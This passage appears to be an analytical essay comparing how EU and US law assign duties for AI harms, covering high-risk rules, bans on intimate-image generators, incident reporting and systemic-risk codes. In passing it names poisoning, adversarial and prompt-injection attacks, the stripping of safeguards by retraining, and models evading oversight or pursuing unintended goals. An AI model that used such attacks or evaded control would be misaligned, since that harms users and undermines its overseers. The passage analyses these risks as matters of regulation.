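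Most duties fall on the "provider", which is roughly the developer, and fewer on the deployer. But a deployer becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. A welfare agency that turned a general chatbot into a tool for deciding benefits would take on all the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer would normally have to share technical documents and known faults with the agency. The developer can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The agency would then be responsible for a model it might be unable to inspect.

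Some harmful algorithms may fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Arkansas formula, which sorted people into groups by fixed rules, might therefore not count as AI. The boundary is unclear, because the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists expert systems among AI technologies, and these also depend on knowledge that people have written down. Someone in Europe harmed by a simple formula would probably have to rely on administrative and data protection law.

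### Bans on harmful designs

The Act's first eight bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover practices such as social scoring and indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. One ban prohibits using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime. It would not cover PredPol, because PredPol makes predictions about places.

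Two more bans apply from 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that do the same with child sexual abuse material. A provider can break either ban in two ways:

- The system's intended purpose is to produce such material.
- The system foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

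The first covers nudify apps, which are harmful by design, and the second covers general image generators that people misuse. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of software made a picture, but covering both partly solves this problem because the provider may be liable in either case.

The European Union lists measures that could count as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. These measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The rules also cover developers of open models, but their duties after discovering misuse depend on how they released the model. It is unclear whether brief retraining to remove a model's safeguards would count as a "significant technical modification". If it did, a developer could release a model with weak safeguards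 and blame whoever removed them.

The bans apply to a deployer who uses a system to make the prohibited material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A pupil who makes a fake naked picture of a classmate is therefore not breaking the Act. The pupil's conduct is a matter for criminal law, and a 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to share such pictures without consent. The Act can still help the classmate by making such apps harder to find. A large company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, but this will not deter a developer abroad whom no authority can identify.

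### Duties that address errors

The Act addresses direct failure through its duties for high-risk systems. A provider must identify foreseeable risks, use representative data, and test the system before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must generate logs automatically, and the deployer must keep them for at least six months, so an investigator could reconstruct how the system reached a decision.

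The Act's rules on human review are sensible on paper. The Act names automation bias and requires providers to design systems so that reviewers can stay aware of it and can overrule or stop the system. But awareness of a bias does not remove it, and the Act does not require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Deployers must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Idaho's appeal officers thought they lacked that authority. For systems that identify people at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Member states may waive this rule for policing and migration if they consider it disproportionate, although the English-test case shows that a wrong match can badly hurt an immigrant.

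None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk systems | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as hiring or benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 |
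| Other systems that were already on the market | Only after a significant change in design |

The exemption in the last row matters most. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. A competitor that launches a similar tool two months later has to meet all of them. The exemption spares companies the expense of reworking products they designed under earlier rules, but it also discourages them from improving those products, because a redesign that made an older tool fairer could bring it under the full set of duties.

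### Attacks on learned models

Article 15 is unusual among laws because it names specific attacks on machine learning models. Where appropriate, providers of high-risk systems must take measures against data poisoning, "model poisoning" through components that someone else trained, inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. These correspond closely to poisoning, evasion and data extraction in the NIST taxonomy. The article does not name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in an email is arguably an input designed to cause a mistake.

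The rule requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties", but the people who corrupted Tay were allowed to talk to it. A court could reasonably decide that the rule still covers them because they were not authorised to change how Tay behaved, though a provider might argue the opposite.

The Article 15 duty also applies only to high-risk systems. Binance's internal AI tool would not have been one, so the article would not have required anyone to secure it, though general rules on financial companies' cybersecurity might have. Article 15 also doesn't cover an ordinary shopping assistant that reads customers' emails. In these cases, a company's reasons to prevent attacks come from contracts, general security law and its own interest.

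### Side effects

The Act's main tool against second-order effects is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Before first using most listed high-risk systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must describe the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer. They must also plan how people will supervise the system and what to do if harm occurs. Companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance have the same duty. All of them must send the results to the supervisory authority, but Article 27 does not require them to consult anyone.

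This tool fits the earlier cases of side effects badly. A home-care agency using AI would normally have to make an assessment, but Starbucks would not, because a coffee chain does not provide a public service. Starbucks would have to inform its workers before introducing a high-risk system, which is a much weaker duty than asking them how unstable hours would affect their lives, and it is doubtful that scheduling by customer forecasts is high-risk. Chicago's gunshot detectors do not clearly match any listed use, and a two-minute delay for someone who calls about a burglary is hard to describe as a violation of a fundamental right.

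Providers also have to manage risks, but only those they could reasonably reduce through a system's design or by providing technical information. They cannot control a police department's staffing, for example. This limit is fair, but it means that nobody has to consider some side effects unless the deployer must do an assessment.

The Act requires high-risk systems that keep learning after launch to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. Predictive policing software, the best-known example, may fall outside this requirement because it ranks places, and the police uses the Act lists as high-risk mostly concern individuals.

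### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models focus on developers instead of particular uses. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, explains how to comply.

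Developers who sign must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

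They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code directs them to three kinds of source, which overlap with the four categories:

| Source | Examples | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the model can do | Finding security flaws; persuading people; evading oversight | Deliberate misuse; loss of control |
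| Propensities: what it tends to do | Inventing information; discriminating; pursuing goals nobody intended | Direct failure |
| Affordances and context: how people release and use it | Access to tools; removable safeguards; number of users | Model vulnerability; second-order effect |

A risk outside the four counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. Fake intimate images have a serious effect, and the Code mentions them as an example to consider. But much older and weaker models can make them, so a developer could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and leave it out. The new ban would still apply. Developers could leave out ordinary romance scams for the same reason, and no ban on AI systems makes up for the missing assessment.

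For each risk, the developer defines levels of danger in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and adds a safety margin. It may release the model only if it judges every risk acceptable. The developer sets these limits itself, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both comply. CSET (2025) considers this process much more rigorous than what companies did before, but notes that signatories need to publish only summaries, and only in some circumstances. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a limit was sensible.

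Under the 2026 amendment, codes do not grant companies a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume they had obeyed the law. Companies may still rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, so signing is useful but not conclusive evidence. The amendment contradicts CSET, which wrote that following the Code would give companies the presumption.

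The experts who led the drafting doubted that the computing threshold would last. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. A fixed threshold can also miss a dangerous model if its developer finds a more efficient way to train it. They recommended that the Commission update the threshold and consider criteria based on capabilities.

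### Large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense. Its rules on systemic risk apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess how their services, including their recommendation algorithms, could spread illegal material or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health, children or people's wellbeing. They must then reduce these risks and pay for an independent audit.

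This duty is probably the EU's best tool against side effects that develop gradually. A platform must examine what happens when its recommendation system works as intended, even if no one has complained. It must also consider deliberate manipulation of its service, which would include the way trolls used TikTok's reporting tool to get other people's posts removed. But only very large companies have this duty, and each company assesses itself before an auditor sees the result.

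When a large platform contains an AI system, the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act overlap. The platform's own risk assessment is the starting point, but the Commission's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a platform's annual assessment revealed that its chatbot produced prohibited images, the officials who read it might need the company's permission before using it in an AI Act case. This restriction protects companies that disclose information for one purpose, but it could make officials collect the same evidence twice.

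### Compulsory incident reports

A legal duty to report could fill some of the gaps in incident databases. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- A death or serious harm to someone's health.
- A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

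Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, gives the deadlines as two to 15 days, depending on the severity and type of incident.

The postponement makes it doubtful that anyone has to report incidents yet. Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Older systems seem to be exempt even after that, because the Act as a whole will not apply to them until their design changes significantly or, for public authorities, until 2030. The records could then contain few incidents from the systems that have been in use longest, and a regulator might wrongly conclude that old systems are safer.

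For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Code sets its own deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Event | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

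Reports must include the chain of events and, eventually, a root cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed. Public incident records often lack these details. Signatories must also consider near misses when assessing risks. Neither system would record a barista's unstable income, because it is not a serious incident under any of the four headings.

### The United States

The main federal guidance on AI is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It advises organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks. Both the framework and NIST's taxonomy of attacks are voluntary, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring the framework. Such guidance can still influence a court's view of what a careful company would have done.

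California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims and a 72-hour reporting deadline, and is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

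California's law focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law therefore doesn't cover wrong benefit decisions or biased hiring tools, however many people they affect. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

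Older laws cover many everyday harms, whether or not the program involved counts as AI. Under federal employment law, an employer can be liable for a hiring method that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. This rule suits direct failures such as biased scoring. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases under this rule low priority, so enforcement now depends more on private lawsuits and the states.

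One of those lawsuits involves many employers relying on the same software. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, alleges that more than 100 employers using Workday's software rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge allowed claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. If that theory prevails, the duty would fall on Workday, which can see the pattern across employers.

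Consumer law can reach deployers too. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish fake intimate images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies to those who publish or host the images, while the EU's new ban applies to the software. The two approaches complement each other, since a software ban may prevent new images but doesn't help victims whose images already exist and need to be removed.

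Product-liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, often without proof of carelessness. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. A revised EU directive explicitly counts software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Both systems mainly compensate for physical or psychological injury and damaged property, so they offer little to someone who has lost a job opportunity or whose working hours have become unpredictable.

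### Harms too small to notice

Lawsuits and incident reports both depend on someone noticing an injury. In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, Lu (2025) argues that many algorithmic harms escape regulation because each instance is too small or intangible to notice. She groups harms by the interest they damage: privacy, autonomy, equality or safety. She adds that two conditions allow small harms to grow. Opacity prevents people from detecting them, and a lack of accountability means nobody has to correct them.

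The argument depends on small effects accumulating. A hundred pieces of personal data analysed together may reveal a great deal about someone, even if each piece reveals little. Manipulation can work the same way. Suppose that each of 100 personalised messages has an independent 1% chance of changing a person's decision. A regulator who examined the messages individually would find nothing worth pursuing, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

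Lu reviewed the law in the United States, the EU and Japan, and concluded that it either omits some types of harm or does not account for how they build up. The AI Act's bans partly support her conclusion. The ban on manipulative techniques covers significant harm to a person or a group, so small losses to many people could perhaps count together, but the ban on exploiting people's age, disability or poverty mentions only significant harm to a person. For example, an app that persuaded a million people in financial difficulty to spend an extra €3 a month would cost them €36 million a year in total but only €36 each.

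In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury, and since 1980 it has accepted that a small harm to a large number of people can qualify. Its ability to address such harms is therefore limited partly by evidence and resources, because it must first discover them.

Lu proposes three remedies. Developers would assess the combined effect of their systems' harms, individuals would gain more rights over how algorithms treat them, and companies would have to disclose more about their use of AI. She presents these as a package because rights are of little use to people who do not know an algorithm has affected them. The argument is persuasive for harms that come from one company's system.

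Lu's proposal is weaker when the harm comes from several companies. If a teenager spends 40 minutes a day on each of five apps, no single company's assessment may look alarming, but the total is over three hours, which only someone with data from all five could see. It would also be difficult to decide how much of any resulting illness each company caused. Lu's claim that the harms are invisible does not fit all of her examples either. A shopper whom security staff wrongly stop as a thief knows about it immediately, but cannot see how often it happens to other people.

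### Which categories the law covers

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026) describes a mapping of more than 1,000 governance documents to classifications of risks, actors, industries and stages in a system's life. The documents come from AGORA, a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that is useful here mainly because it extends beyond any one country. The mapping also records each document's legislative status, so a user can separate laws in force from bills that may never pass.

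Such a map can show which subjects legislators have neglected, but the number of documents that mention a risk is a poor measure of protection against it. Even fifty voluntary guidelines on data poisoning might oblige nobody to act, whereas one sentence in Article 15 will bind every provider of a new high-risk system in the EU. A better test for each category is whether a particular party has an enforceable duty, and when that duty begins.

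By that test, EU law covers harm by design best. Its rules on direct failure are thorough but late, and its rules on model vulnerability apply to the same limited group of systems. Misuse of ordinary products and second-order effects are covered less consistently. Structural risks are covered least, because nearly all of these duties bind one organisation at a time.

| Category | Duty-holder | Legal tool | Date of application | Main gap |
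|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse: harm by design | Developers; professional users | AI Act bans | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for intimate images and child abuse material | Private users; anonymous developers abroad |
| Deliberate misuse of ordinary systems | Developers of the most advanced models | AI Act duties on systemic risk, with the voluntary Code | August 2025 | Everyday fraud |
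| | Large US developers | California and New York laws | January 2026; January 2027 | Anything short of a catastrophe |
| Direct failure | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | AI Act rules on testing, accuracy and human oversight | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Older systems; possibly fixed formulas |
| | US employers and other deployers | Discrimination and consumer law | Already applies | Victims must notice and prove the harm |
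| Second-order effect | Public bodies, some lenders and insurers | AI Act impact assessment | 2 December 2027 | Most private employers; uses not on the list |
| | Very large online platforms | Digital Services Act risk assessment | Since 2023 for the first platforms | Smaller companies; harm spread across several companies |
| Model vulnerability | Providers of high-risk systems | AI Act, Article 15 | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Ordinary business tools and assistants |
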